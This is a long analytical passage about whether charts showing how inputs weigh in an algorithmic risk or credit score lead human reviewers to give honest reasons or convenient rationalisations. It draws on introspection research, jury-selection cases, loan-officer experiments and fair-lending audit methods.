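The argument that visible inputs supply excuses starts from the claim that judges often do not know what led them to a decision. A judge who sees how a risk assessment weighed each fact, and who must respond in writing, may therefore be unable to give her real reasons, which is what supporters of visible inputs expect her to do. On this argument, people who have to explain a decision look for grounds that their audience would accept, and a chart of how much each fact contributed to the score gives them a list of such grounds. Reviewers who see the chart may then write fuller explanations that reflect their actual reasoning no better than the short ones they wrote before.

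A loan officer might, without realising it, hold women to a stricter standard than men. Such an officer would be inclined to refuse the woman who wants $12,000 and has a score of 44%. With the chart, the officer could write that the loan is well above the average size and would pay off existing debts. Both statements are true, and both match bars that point left. If a man with the same figures applied, the officer would approve him and write that he works full-time, which is the longest bar pointing right. Most charts have bars in both directions, so they can support whichever decision the officer prefers.

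### How well people know their own reasons

The psychological half of the argument goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In its best-known example, passers-by were shown four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The shares choosing each pair, from left to right, were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, people gave reasons for their choice but nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly.

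Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation answer much as an outsider would, by looking for a plausible cause of the choice, such as quality of workmanship rather than position in a row. On this account, their answers can be correct, because the plausible cause is sometimes the real one.

Another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, is closer to a reviewer's work. Participants read a file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied facts about her, such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants rated her and then said how much each fact had affected their ratings. Their answers were close to the guesses of people who had never seen the file, but mostly far from the effects the researchers measured. The exception was their ratings of her intelligence, which they correctly said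 her academic record had affected.

Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report on, and that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate. A reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found clear signs that participants had access to what had influenced them. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is supposed to detect. A shopper might report her thoughts about the fabric accurately and still be unable to report that she had looked at the last pair in a different frame of mind. The critics suggested asking under what conditions people know their own reasons, which seems the more useful question for courts and lenders too. For example, a judge probably knows that a defendant's two earlier arrests worried her, but she is less likely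 to know whether his haircut did.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many didn't notice and explained why they preferred it. The researchers compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found very few differences in wording. If the same holds for loan files, a supervisor cannot pick out the rationalisations by reading carefully.

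### Jurors, police chiefs and a war-crimes appeal

Participants in the stocking and photograph studies faced no penalty for an embarrassing answer, but in jury selection, US law sometimes forces lawyers to find acceptable grounds for rejecting a juror. Trial lawyers may reject a certain number of potential jurors without explanation, but since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) prosecutors may not do so because of race. If the other side objects, the lawyer must offer a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

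In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, Sommers and Norton (2007) asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to play the prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant. Participants had to strike one of two men from the jury. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was an advertising executive who distrusted statistics. Photographs showed one man as Black and the other as white, and the researchers swapped the races for half of the participants.

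Participants struck the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% of the time when he was white. Race therefore made the difference for at least 24 in every 100 people, but fewer than one in ten mentioned it. Participants tended to cite the police articles when the journalist was Black and the distrust of statistics when the executive was Black. Both reasons are plausible. About half of the participants would have struck the journalist whatever his race, and for them the police articles may well have been the real reason. But their answers looked like those of the people for whom race was decisive.

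In Sommers and Norton's experiment, people picked whichever fact suited their choice. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found that people also change how much a fact ought to count. Participants assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but poorly educated, and others were well educated but not streetwise. Participants decided that the job required whatever the man had, rather than claiming that the woman had weaker credentials. Education, for example, mattered more when the man was educated. When the job was professor of women's studies, the woman had the advantage. This pattern gives reason to doubt that a chart will discipline reviewers, because they can use it to say which inputs deserve weight.

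In the same paper, the discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. This fits the finding that accountability works best when people expect it before they decide.

The evidence from real judges comes from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016). The researchers gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes with the file of an appeal against a conviction for helping to commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. They varied how strongly the precedent favoured the defendant and whether he was sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the defendant's character had a large one. The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction almost nine times in ten and the sympathetic defendant's about four times in ten. Their written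 reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention his character.

The sample was only thirty-two judges, working quickly on an unfamiliar body of law with nothing at stake, so the missing effect of precedent is weak evidence that precedent never matters. The gap between the two defendants is harder to dismiss, and so is the judges' silence about it, since they write reasons for a living. It is impossible to say whether any of them knew that the man's character had swayed them. They may have sincerely believed in their legal arguments, or they may have deliberately left the influence of his character out of their written reasons.

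### Whether explanations move responsibility to the machine

People can also use an excuse to disown a decision. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations may make this easier. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, in which blaming someone means responding to the reasons they acted on. A system that produces reasons seems to act on them, so people may come to treat it as a proper target of blame. Explanations also make the system seem more capable, and people blame those who seem able to have prevented a harm.

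Lima and colleagues worry that blame will also shift to the people the system makes decisions about. Telling a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision suggests that she could have changed it, even when she couldn't, for example because she lacked collateral and had no way to get any. Developers choose what the explanation contains, so they can use it to draw attention away from their own role in the decision.

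The argument is conceptual and concerns developers and applicants more than reviewers. Lima and colleagues leave reviewers largely to future work, noting that they might push responsibility onto applicants or absorb it from developers because they are closest to the harm. The argument is also aimed at explanations that a separate method produces after the fact for a model too complex to read. Lima and colleagues would prefer a model simple enough to read, such as a logistic regression. The prediction about blame has so far found little support. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants, found that whether a system was explainable made no difference to how much people blamed it, its developers or its users. Blame depended instead on whether people thought that blaming a machine made sense at all.

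Those participants were onlookers, but Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied people who made the decisions themselves. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. About half of them also saw a chart of how much each input contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and participants were never told whether their own answers were right. Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning had been, how competent it was, and how far the outcome was due to the AI.

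Matschak and colleagues conclude that charts have two opposite effects. People who found the AI's reasoning clearer were less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, after controlling for their other ratings. But they also trusted the AI more and gave it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with more of these mistakes. Overall, the harmful effect was larger.

The results support a more modest conclusion. The researchers randomly assigned only the charts, and seeing a chart correlated at 0.10 with giving the AI responsibility and at 0.105 with switching to a wrong answer. Both fall below the roughly 0.14 needed for conventional statistical significance with 200 people. The strong correlations are between the ratings, such as 0.625 between clarity and responsibility, and people who give high ratings on every question would produce similar correlations without any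 chart. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have credited it for that reason.

They may even have been right to do so. One statement was that the AI "should get credit for most of what was accomplished on this task". Someone who agrees with this after changing several answers because of the AI is reporting accurately. Similarly, a loan officer who follows the model and writes that she did may be shirking her duty, but she isn't rationalising her decision.

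### Whether explanations persuade

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence that explanations change decisions. The study took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. Its 228 participants, of whom 72 were staff or experienced judges and 156 were students or recent graduates, decided which of 48 real proposals for improving access to health care should go on to the next round. The suggested time was two and a half minutes per proposal. Participants sometimes worked alone, sometimes saw whether GPT-4 would pass or reject the proposal, and sometimes also saw its written rationale.

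Screeners agreed with the AI 54% of the time when they couldn't see its recommendation, 73% when they could, and 75% when they could also read the rationale. The rationale seems to add almost nothing overall, but the picture changes when the AI's grounds for rejection are separated into matters of fact, such as whether a prototype existed, and matters of opinion, chiefly whether the proposal was worth a reader's time.

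| The AI's recommendation | Passed by screeners alone | With the recommendation | With the recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a matter of fact | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Reject on a matter of opinion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

The rationale made a clear difference only in the last row, where screeners had no fact to look up. The pattern was similar for experts and novices. For bail, this suggests that an explanation would sway a judge more on whether the defendant is "a danger to the community" than on whether he missed a court date.

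The extra agreement did not lead to better choices. In this first version of the study, screeners who saw only the recommendation picked higher-quality proposals than either of the other groups. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than alone, and that rationales did not improve quality further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes an even newer version, which says the rationales led people to reject good proposals by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

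The mouse clicks recorded in the first version provide some evidence on the other side. When the AI rejected a proposal on a matter of fact and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it. Lane and colleagues interpret this as scrutiny, but it could equally be that screeners who already disagreed with the AI went looking for support.

These results do not necessarily apply to contribution charts. GPT-4's rationales were fluent arguments of around 200 words, and Lane and colleagues stress that the rationales did not describe how the model had reached its answer. A contribution chart presents numbers, such as a bar marked −0.30, without an argument. This difference may shrink, though, because researchers have built systems that use a language model to turn a contribution chart into a short narrative.

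Persuasion is also different from making excuses. If the AI's rationale convinced a screener that a proposal was weak, and she then repeated it, she would be giving her actual reason for rejecting the proposal. That reason would be second-hand and perhaps wrong, but not a rationalisation. The screeners only ticked the criterion that a rejected proposal had failed and wrote no reasons of their own, so the study can't show whether they were persuaded or making excuses.

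### What the argument leaves open

None of the psychological experiments showed anyone a model. They make a good case that people give acceptable reasons for decisions with other causes, but the argument needs the further claim that a chart makes this worse. Their own results suggest that it may not make much difference. Sommers and Norton's participants needed only a short profile of each juror to find a respectable reason. A loan officer has a whole file, and she could cite the size of the loan without ever seeing a bar for it. If excuses are already plentiful, a chart adds a few more to a large supply. (By the same reasoning, taking the chart away would not make her honest.)

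A chart could even make excuses harder to find. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants stopped discriminating when they settled on their criteria in advance, and a model's weights are also criteria set before the applicant applies. If the chart gives loan amount the same −0.30 in two files, an officer who treats it as decisive for a woman and trivial for a man is departing from that weight in at least one of them. This helps only if she has to explain departures from the weights as well as from the recommendation, and only if the weights themselves are unbiased.

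A false reason on record also helps a complainant more than no reason does. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the US Supreme Court considered a Texas murder trial in which prosecutors had struck 10 of the 11 eligible Black jurors and given race-neutral reasons. The Court compared the jurors' answers and found that several of these reasons applied just as well to white jurors the prosecutors had accepted. It concluded that race explained the strikes. The prosecutors' reasons could be used as evidence against them only because they had been required to give them.

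Reasons taken from a chart should be easier to compare in this way than reasons in an officer's own words. If an officer refuses a woman because of the loan amount, an auditor can list the men who got larger loans. The auditor has nothing to search for if the reason is "not a suitable applicant." But with 14 inputs, an officer can nearly always find one on which the woman she refused did worse than a particular man she approved. It also took years of litigation to discredit the reasons in Miller-El's case, and few people would make that effort over a $12,000 loan.

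### Evidence that would count against it

If the excuse argument is right, charts will make reviewers cite more inputs, but the inputs they cite will match the ones that influence their decisions no better than before. To test this, researchers could give loan officers the same file with either a $12,000 loan or an average one, and show a chart to a random half of the officers. Suppose that without a chart, 60% refuse the larger loan and 40% refuse the average one, so the amount makes the difference for about 20 in every 100 officers. Suppose also that 25 in 100 give the amount as their main reason for refusing. The argument is right if charts raise that 25 to 50 while the 20 stays the same, because at least 30 officers in 100 would then be citing the amount when it did not decide their answer.

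If charts instead raised both numbers to 50, the reasons would have become fuller and more faithful together, which would contradict the argument. A fall to 20 in the number of officers who cited the amount would also count against it, since fewer would be using the amount as an excuse. Even if the totals matched, the officers who cited the amount might not be the ones who relied on it, so researchers would want to see the same agreement for several inputs before rejecting the argument.

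A stricter test would show loan officers a chart with equally long bars for gender and loan amount. If the excuse argument is right, officers who follow the model's refusal should cite the loan amount and not mention gender. If many of them wrote that gender had counted against the applicant, or overrode the model and gave that as the reason, the chart would have prompted an admission that does not serve as an excuse. Part of this test already exists, because Goyal and colleagues collected short written reasons in their loan experiment.

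## The case for judging patterns of decisions instead of stated reasons

A third view is that fairness depends on whether a reviewer treats similar people alike, which nobody can learn from the reason she gives to one of them. People who hold this view would spend less effort on what reviewers write and more on counting what they decide. They disagree with both those who expect honest reasons from reviewers and those who expect excuses, who tend to assume that a true reason for each decision would show whether the decisions were fair.

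### Thirty-three true reasons

Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply for loans, and 30 people in each group have a short job history. Officer A refuses 24 of those women and 9 of those men, and approves everyone else, so she overlooks a short job history in 21 men but only 6 women. Yet in all 33 refusal letters she truthfully cites the short job history. Her reasons even seem to be faithful, because she refused nobody with a long job history, so a longer one would apparently have changed each refusal.

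Her approval rates are 52% for women and 82% for men, a parity ratio of 0.63. A colleague, Officer B, also handles 100 applications. She refuses every applicant with a short job history, 24 women and 9 men.

| | Officer A: women | Officer A: men | Officer B: women | Officer B: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short job history | 30 | 30 | 24 | 9 |
| Refused, citing job history | 24 | 9 | 24 | 9 |
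| Approval rate | 52% | 82% | 52% | 82% |
| Refusal rate among short job histories | 80% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The two officers sent the same letters and have the same parity ratio. Only the last row, which compares like cases, shows that Officer A held women to a stricter standard (disparate treatment, in US law). Officer B applied one rule to everyone, but her rule may still be indirectly biased if job history is a proxy for gender (disparate impact).

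US credit regulation now treats the two officers very differently. According to *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), from the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the end of the effects test should matter most for products such as credit cards and personal loans, because disparate impact claims survive for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and under some state laws. Officer A's conduct is still unlawful, but the CFPB now looks for "direct evidence of intentional discrimination", according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Officer A's 33 letters would not give an examiner that evidence, because they are all true.

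The example does not make stated reasons useless. As in *Miller-El*, they tell an auditor which files to compare.

### Questioning a model and questioning a person

An auditor could ask Officer A whether she would have approved a particular woman if the woman had been a man. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that such answers are unreliable because people lie and often don't know their own reasons. With a model, the auditor can change one input, rerun the model and read the result, and can do this for every applicant or for thousands of invented ones.

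Nobody needs to understand the code to do this. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which builds the screener from past data. People choose the outcome to predict, the available inputs, the training data and the training procedure, and the screener follows more or less mechanically from those choices. Bias therefore enters through human choices, which can leave records. If a firm says it trained its model to predict attendance because it values attendance most, a court can compare that claim with years of the firm's performance reviews.

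The argument depends on firms keeping these records and handing them over. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. They also note that companies selling models to public agencies prefer to keep the details secret.

They mostly compare decisions made by models with decisions made by people. They point out that when the two are combined, records can show exactly where a person overrode the model, but a list of overrides doesn't show why. Comparing men and women with the same score can also mislead. Suppose an officer thinks the college input is unfair, so she approves women from women's colleges who score 44% and refuses men with the same score. She seems to favour women, but she may only be correcting the model. To judge her fairly, the auditor would have to compare people with similar jobs and loans instead of similar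 scores.

### Why Green would not rely on the reviewer

Many laws use human reviewers as the safeguard, which is odd if reviewers are so hard to question. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk assessments. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress the reviewer's discretion, and seven require the reviewer's involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues these policies have two flaws.

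One is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. In the research he reviews, people often follow wrong recommendations and override correct ones, and judges are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. He cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. The difficulty may come partly from the task itself, since an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

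This evidence covers what reviewers decide but not the reasons they give, and a judge who overrides a tool unwisely may still explain honestly why she did it. Some of the evidence is also positive, as staff at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls the effects of human involvement "mixed", which seems fairer than saying that people can't oversee these tools.

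The other flaw is that a weak safeguard makes a bad tool look acceptable and shifts blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the officers could have been more careful, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, since they chose to use the system. Baum and colleagues wanted a reviewer who could fairly take the blame for a decision, but Green worries that she will be blamed whether or not it is fair.

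He finds a similar evasion in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion as the safeguard and upheld the sentence because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a tool that may never change a sentence, and if the tool may change one, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

### Making the institution justify the tool

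Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to argue in writing that the algorithm is appropriate for those decisions and show evidence that staff can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it.

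Gillis and Simons (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Explanation < Justification* by asking what an explanation is for. They imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a crash and finds a report explaining what forces loosened a wheel. The report may be accurate, but the driver wants Ford, which had serviced the car a month earlier, to justify why the wheel came off. Likewise, a lender would have to justify using colleges in its model at all.

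Gillis and Simons would have institutions give this justification to a regulator with the power and expertise to question it. A lender would have to explain what outcome it trained the model to predict, how it chose the data and inputs, and how its officers' discretion combines with the model to affect overall results. Nobody can determine that combined effect from a single file. Gillis and Simons also fear that individual explanations can distract people. If Facebook let users see how their News Feed would change if they were female or lived in California, many would feel that the company had explained itself and might stop asking why it ranks posts as it does.

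Scholars who want to test whole systems disagree about what to test. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) proposes testing outcomes, partly by comparing borrowers in similar situations. In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a statistical test of the inputs, meant to stop a model from systematically penalising qualified members of protected groups.

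### What a refused applicant is owed

People who are denied a loan or jailed before trial want to know about their own case. Telling a rejected borrower that the lender's parity ratio is 0.97 doesn't answer her question or give her anything to contest. Even Metikoš (2025), in a column titled *A Procedural Sedative*, calls the European right to an explanation one of the most important remedies for individuals.

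Reviewers also cannot identify the victims from patterns alone. If Officer A had treated women as she treated men, she would have refused 9 of the 30 women with a short job history instead of 24. About 15 women therefore lost loans because of their gender, but nobody can say which 15. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), which Kleinberg and colleagues discuss. A Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer showed that death sentences were relatively more common when the offender was Black and the victim white. The Court demanded proof of discrimination in his own case, and objected that his argument would extend to every similar capital case in the state. A lender could reopen all 24 files at modest cost, but the Court would not accept reopening every similar death sentence.

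Supporters of the third view still see a role for individual judgment. Green would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly to people, and entirely to people if the tool is untrustworthy. He also lists written justifications for overrides among the safeguards that researchers should test. Gillis and Simons accept individual explanations when these help an institution to justify itself, but doubt that most applicants can understand an explanation, recognise that it reveals a violation and then act on it. Regulators exist partly to pursue problems that no one person has enough incentive to pursue alone.

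This is a good reply for bias, since no refused woman could have discovered Officer A's double standard from her own letter. It is weaker for factual errors. If a risk assessment counts another man's arrest against the defendant, the defendant is probably the person best placed to notice, but he can do so only if someone shows him the inputs, and auditing the court's overall results is no substitute for that.

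### How many decisions a pattern needs

Patterns also take a lot of decisions to detect. Suppose an officer approves 50% of women and 60% of men with similar files. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an officer who treats both groups alike has a 5% chance of looking biased. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. An officer who decides 15 applications a week, half of them from women, would need about a year to make 770 decisions. If only applicants with a short job history count as comparable cases, and they make up 60% of the total, the officer would need more than a year and a half.

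Officer A is easier to catch because her gap is large. If she had treated men and women with short job histories alike, a gap of 80% against 30% would appear by chance less than once in a thousand such audits. But she could reply that the women had also asked for larger loans. Each extra input the auditor matches leaves fewer comparable people. Four more yes-or-no inputs would divide her 30 women into 16 groups, with fewer than two women in each on average. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same difficulty at a firm that has hired ten people in five years and could cite 20 relevant qualifications.

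Green's proposal helps here because it puts the burden of proof on the agency, which may not use the tool if the evidence is too thin to show that oversight works. The agency can run its experiments before adopting the tool, then track overrides across all its staff to check for racial disparities. Large courts have plenty of cases to count, as an earlier study of New York judges' bail decisions shows. But pooling decisions can hide bias, because the biases of an officer who favours men and one who favours women can cancel each other out.

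Testing a model can avoid much of the sample-size problem. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) proposes testing lenders' pricing rules in a controlled setting before anyone uses them, which is not possible with human decisions. The closest equivalent for loan officers is to give them invented files that differ only in the applicant's gender. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which employers in Boston and Chicago received fictitious CVs. Those with white-sounding names got 50% more replies than otherwise identical CVs with African-American-sounding names. A lender could hide similar pairs among its officers' real files, but it would need many pairs to judge any one officer.

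When auditors only count decisions, an officer can also pass by making the wrong correction. Officer A could equalise her rates by refusing 15 more men with short job histories. She would then pass both the parity test and the comparison of like cases without approving any more women. An auditor would need to look at her reasons, or at how many of her borrowers repaid, to see that she had only become harsher.

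All these checks need records that many lenders may not have. Gillis and Simons note that discrimination claims against mortgage lenders became easier after a 1975 law made lenders disclose applications and their outcomes. That law does not cover a $12,000 loan to pay off credit cards. A lender whose data leave out gender, as Prosper's did, also cannot compare men with women. An auditor would want each applicant's inputs, score, decision and stated reason in one file, even if the officer had seen only the score.

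## What reviewers write when they see how inputs were weighed

The loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues produced a small set of files recording each borrower's inputs, the model's prediction and the participant's answer. For some borrowers, the researchers also asked for a written reason. Only some participants saw a chart of input contributions, so the experiment is the most direct evidence on whether a chart changes what people write.

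### Six groups and about 2,800 reasons

The researchers divided 350 people into six groups. Everyone judged ten borrowers, learned about the gap between the model's approval rates for men and women, and then judged ten more.

| How the bias worked | What participants learned halfway | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through gender | The gap | 51 people | 68 people |
| Through college | The gap, plus how strongly each college is associated with gender | 48 people | 69 people |
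| Through college | The gap, plus a general warning about proxies | 45 people | 69 people |

Nobody mentioned fairness to participants before the halfway point, so the first ten profiles show what people notice without a hint. Participants saw the model's prediction for each borrower and answered on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. For four of every ten profiles, they also had to explain in writing why they agreed or disagreed with the model. These four were always a man and a woman predicted to repay on time, and a man and a woman predicted to pay late. Each person therefore gave eight reasons, for about 2,800 in all.

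Participants wrote their reasons after they had answered, and research on accountability suggests that people tend to defend decisions they have already made. The question was also about the model, and someone explaining why she agreed with an AI will naturally write about the AI. A reason that mentions a bar on the chart therefore may not describe what settled her own view.

### Trying to ignore gender

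In the first ten profiles, participants without charts rarely mentioned gender, although the profiles included it. Participants with charts often wrote that they were trying to "ignore gender". When they mentioned gender in explaining an answer about a woman, they had usually predicted that she would repay on time or chosen the neutral answer.

Many participants brought up gender, the input they had most reason to avoid. This is a point in favour of showing it to them, because if reviewers used the visible inputs as excuses, we would expect them to keep quiet about gender.

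A participant can write that they ignored gender and still be influenced by it, because the model's prediction already includes the gender bar. For the woman who wants $12,000 and has a 44% score, a participant might disregard the −0.40 for gender but still start from the model's prediction of "late", which includes it. To remove gender's effect, the participant would have to redo the sum without that bar, which wasn't possible because the experiment's charts were incomplete.

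An outsider can check some of these reasons against the chart. One participant who had learned about the gap still agreed that a woman would pay late, citing "the large amount of negatives aside from gender", which anyone can test by covering the gender bar. Another agreed with a "late" prediction for a woman because she seemed to have more negatives than positives. The researchers note that the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the gender bar. Gender therefore decided the comparison this participant relied on, though the participant did not mention it and may not have thought about it.

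A few participants did well without any chart. After learning about the gap, one overturned a "late" prediction for a woman because the model had approved a man with the same occupation. People who distrust stated reasons would want an auditor to compare similar cases in this way.

### "Didn't go to a good college"

In the college groups, the researchers used only liberal arts colleges with similar national rankings, so that reputation would not explain any difference between them. Participants without charts relied on their own impressions. One had never heard of Kenyon College, and another thought a co-educational college was not particularly prestigious, although attending one counted in an applicant's favour in the model.

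Participants who saw charts tended to repeat the model's assessment. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", and another wrote that an applicant's co-educational college "is listed as a good one". The rankings supported neither judgement.

These reasons may have been sincere, even if they look like rationalisations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a paper on how people rate AI responses, distinguishes between reporting a perceived quality and identifying the cue behind that perception. The first participant may have sincerely come to think the college was poor because she saw a red bar. Her reason would then report her opinion accurately without showing where it came from. "Listed as a good one" is more open because it refers back to the chart.

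She also could not have learned from a single file that her reason applied only to women. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) formally defines an explanation as contributing to proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected characteristic but all the real people it applies to share that characteristic. An auditor could apply this definition to written reasons by collecting every file in which an officer cites a poor college and checking whether all the applicants are women. This works only if the officer names the college, so a chart that prompts the officer to name it can make a biased decision easier to trace even while it makes the bias more persuasive.

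### What the same participants decided

In both versions of the model, charts led participants to predict that fewer women would repay on time. The table compares participants with and without charts on the first ten profiles. A dagger marks statistically significant differences.

| Difference made by charts | Bias through gender | Bias through college |
|---|---|---|
| Women expected to repay on time | −13 points† | −7 points† |
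| Men expected to repay on time | −4 points | 0 |
| Parity ratio | −0.13† | −0.10† |
| Rating of the model's fairness (five-point scale) | −0.89† | +0.11 |
| People who gave unfairness to a gender as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points† | −3 points |

Each participant judged five women, so a fall of 13 points means about two fewer approvals of women for every three participants. In the college groups, people followed the bias without noticing it. In the gender groups, they noticed it and called it unfair, and many wrote that they were ignoring gender, but as a group they still moved towards the model's bias.

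The people who wrote about ignoring gender tended to side with the women, so most of the fall may come from participants who never mentioned gender. The results are averages for whole groups, so they can't show which participants marked women down.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that charts may help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions. The reasons participants gave about colleges can be explained at least as well by persuasion, since participants seem to have accepted the model's rating of the colleges. If persuasion is the problem, a lender could correct it by explaining what the college bar in the chart represents. That explanation wouldn't stop an officer who only wants an acceptable reason to write down, because the officer would find another one in the file.

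By the study's measure, charts also made people's predictions slightly more accurate, by four percentage points in the gender groups and two in the college groups. The researchers had built the gender gap into the repayment data, so following the bias made predictions more accurate. They had also asked participants to predict repayment, not to decide who should get a loan. Someone could believe that women in this pool repay less often and still think it wrong to refuse them for that. A real loan officer has to decide whom to refuse, and might resist a chart's gender bar more than these participants did.

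### Why disclosure only made up lost ground

Halfway through, participants learned about the gap and the 80% rule. How this affected their decisions depended on whether they also had charts.

| Change in the parity ratio | Gender: gap | College: gap and general warning | College: gap and gender associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, for people without charts | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Disclosure, for people with charts | +0.09 | +0.10† | +0.16† |
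| Charts and disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

Among people without charts, only the college associations had a clear effect, and only on what they noticed. They rated the model as less fair, but their decisions did not become reliably fairer. Goyal and colleagues think these participants knew the model was biased but didn't know which predictions to overturn.

The written reasons support this. One participant who saw charts had learned about the gap and thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but did not know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating. Participants who had seen the associations could find the bar for college and object to it. Several wrote that the model gave a women's college an unfairly strong negative weight.

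Yet people who had both charts and disclosure did no better than people who had neither. Charts alone lowered the parity ratio by 0.10 in the college groups, and disclosure offset most of that drop. The estimate of +0.03 in the last column is uncertain by about 0.07 either way, so a modest benefit is possible. Goyal and colleagues conclude that people are still more willing to accept a prediction that comes with a chart, even after they learn that the model is biased.

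Many participants who acknowledged the bias in writing still agreed that the woman would pay late, or chose the neutral answer, which the researchers counted as agreement with the model. This seemingly harsh rule is realistic, because an officer who has doubts but does nothing leaves the refusal in place. Others could not remember which colleges were co-educational, and a few trusted the model regardless, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

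No group judged all twenty profiles without a disclosure, so practice may explain some of the change. Participants also learned from the mention of the 80% rule what the researchers hoped to see. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showed a model's bias between groups on the chart. Their 48 lay participants treated parole candidates more evenly than they did unaided.

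### Reasons that a keyword search misses

Goyal and colleagues found the reasons about gender and college by searching for words such as "female" and "university", the names of colleges, and misspellings like "skool". They also read a random sample of the other reasons for signs of over-reliance on the model. They describe patterns with words like "often" and "rarely" without giving counts, so readers can't tell whether 10% or 60% of the people with charts wrote about ignoring gender.

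A search for "gender" also misses rationalisations. A participant who marks a woman down because of her gender but writes "loan amount too high" has used none of the keywords. The study therefore gives good evidence that charts lead some people to mention gender in their reasons, but hardly any evidence on whether the other reasons are true.

The researchers recruited members of the public online and paid them about $15 an hour. Nobody would question the participants' reasons or overturn their decisions. The borrowers' genders were also artificial. It is hard to guess in which direction these differences affected the results. A professional with a compliance manual might mention gender less than these participants did, because she knows it would look bad.

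### When people judge the model and not the person

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 US crowdworkers to assess a model by its inputs. The model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend and was built on real data from Broward County, Florida. Participants read a defendant's profile, made their own prediction, and then saw the model's prediction with an explanation in one of the four styles from Binns and colleagues. They rated how fair the model's method was and wrote why. Half saw a model that counted being African American against a defendant, and the rest saw a corrected version in which race had almost no weight.

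Some of the cases were so close that changing the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants rated these predictions as less fair. The most effective explanation stated the reversal outright, for example that the model would have predicted no reoffending if the defendant had been white. One participant called this racial profiling.

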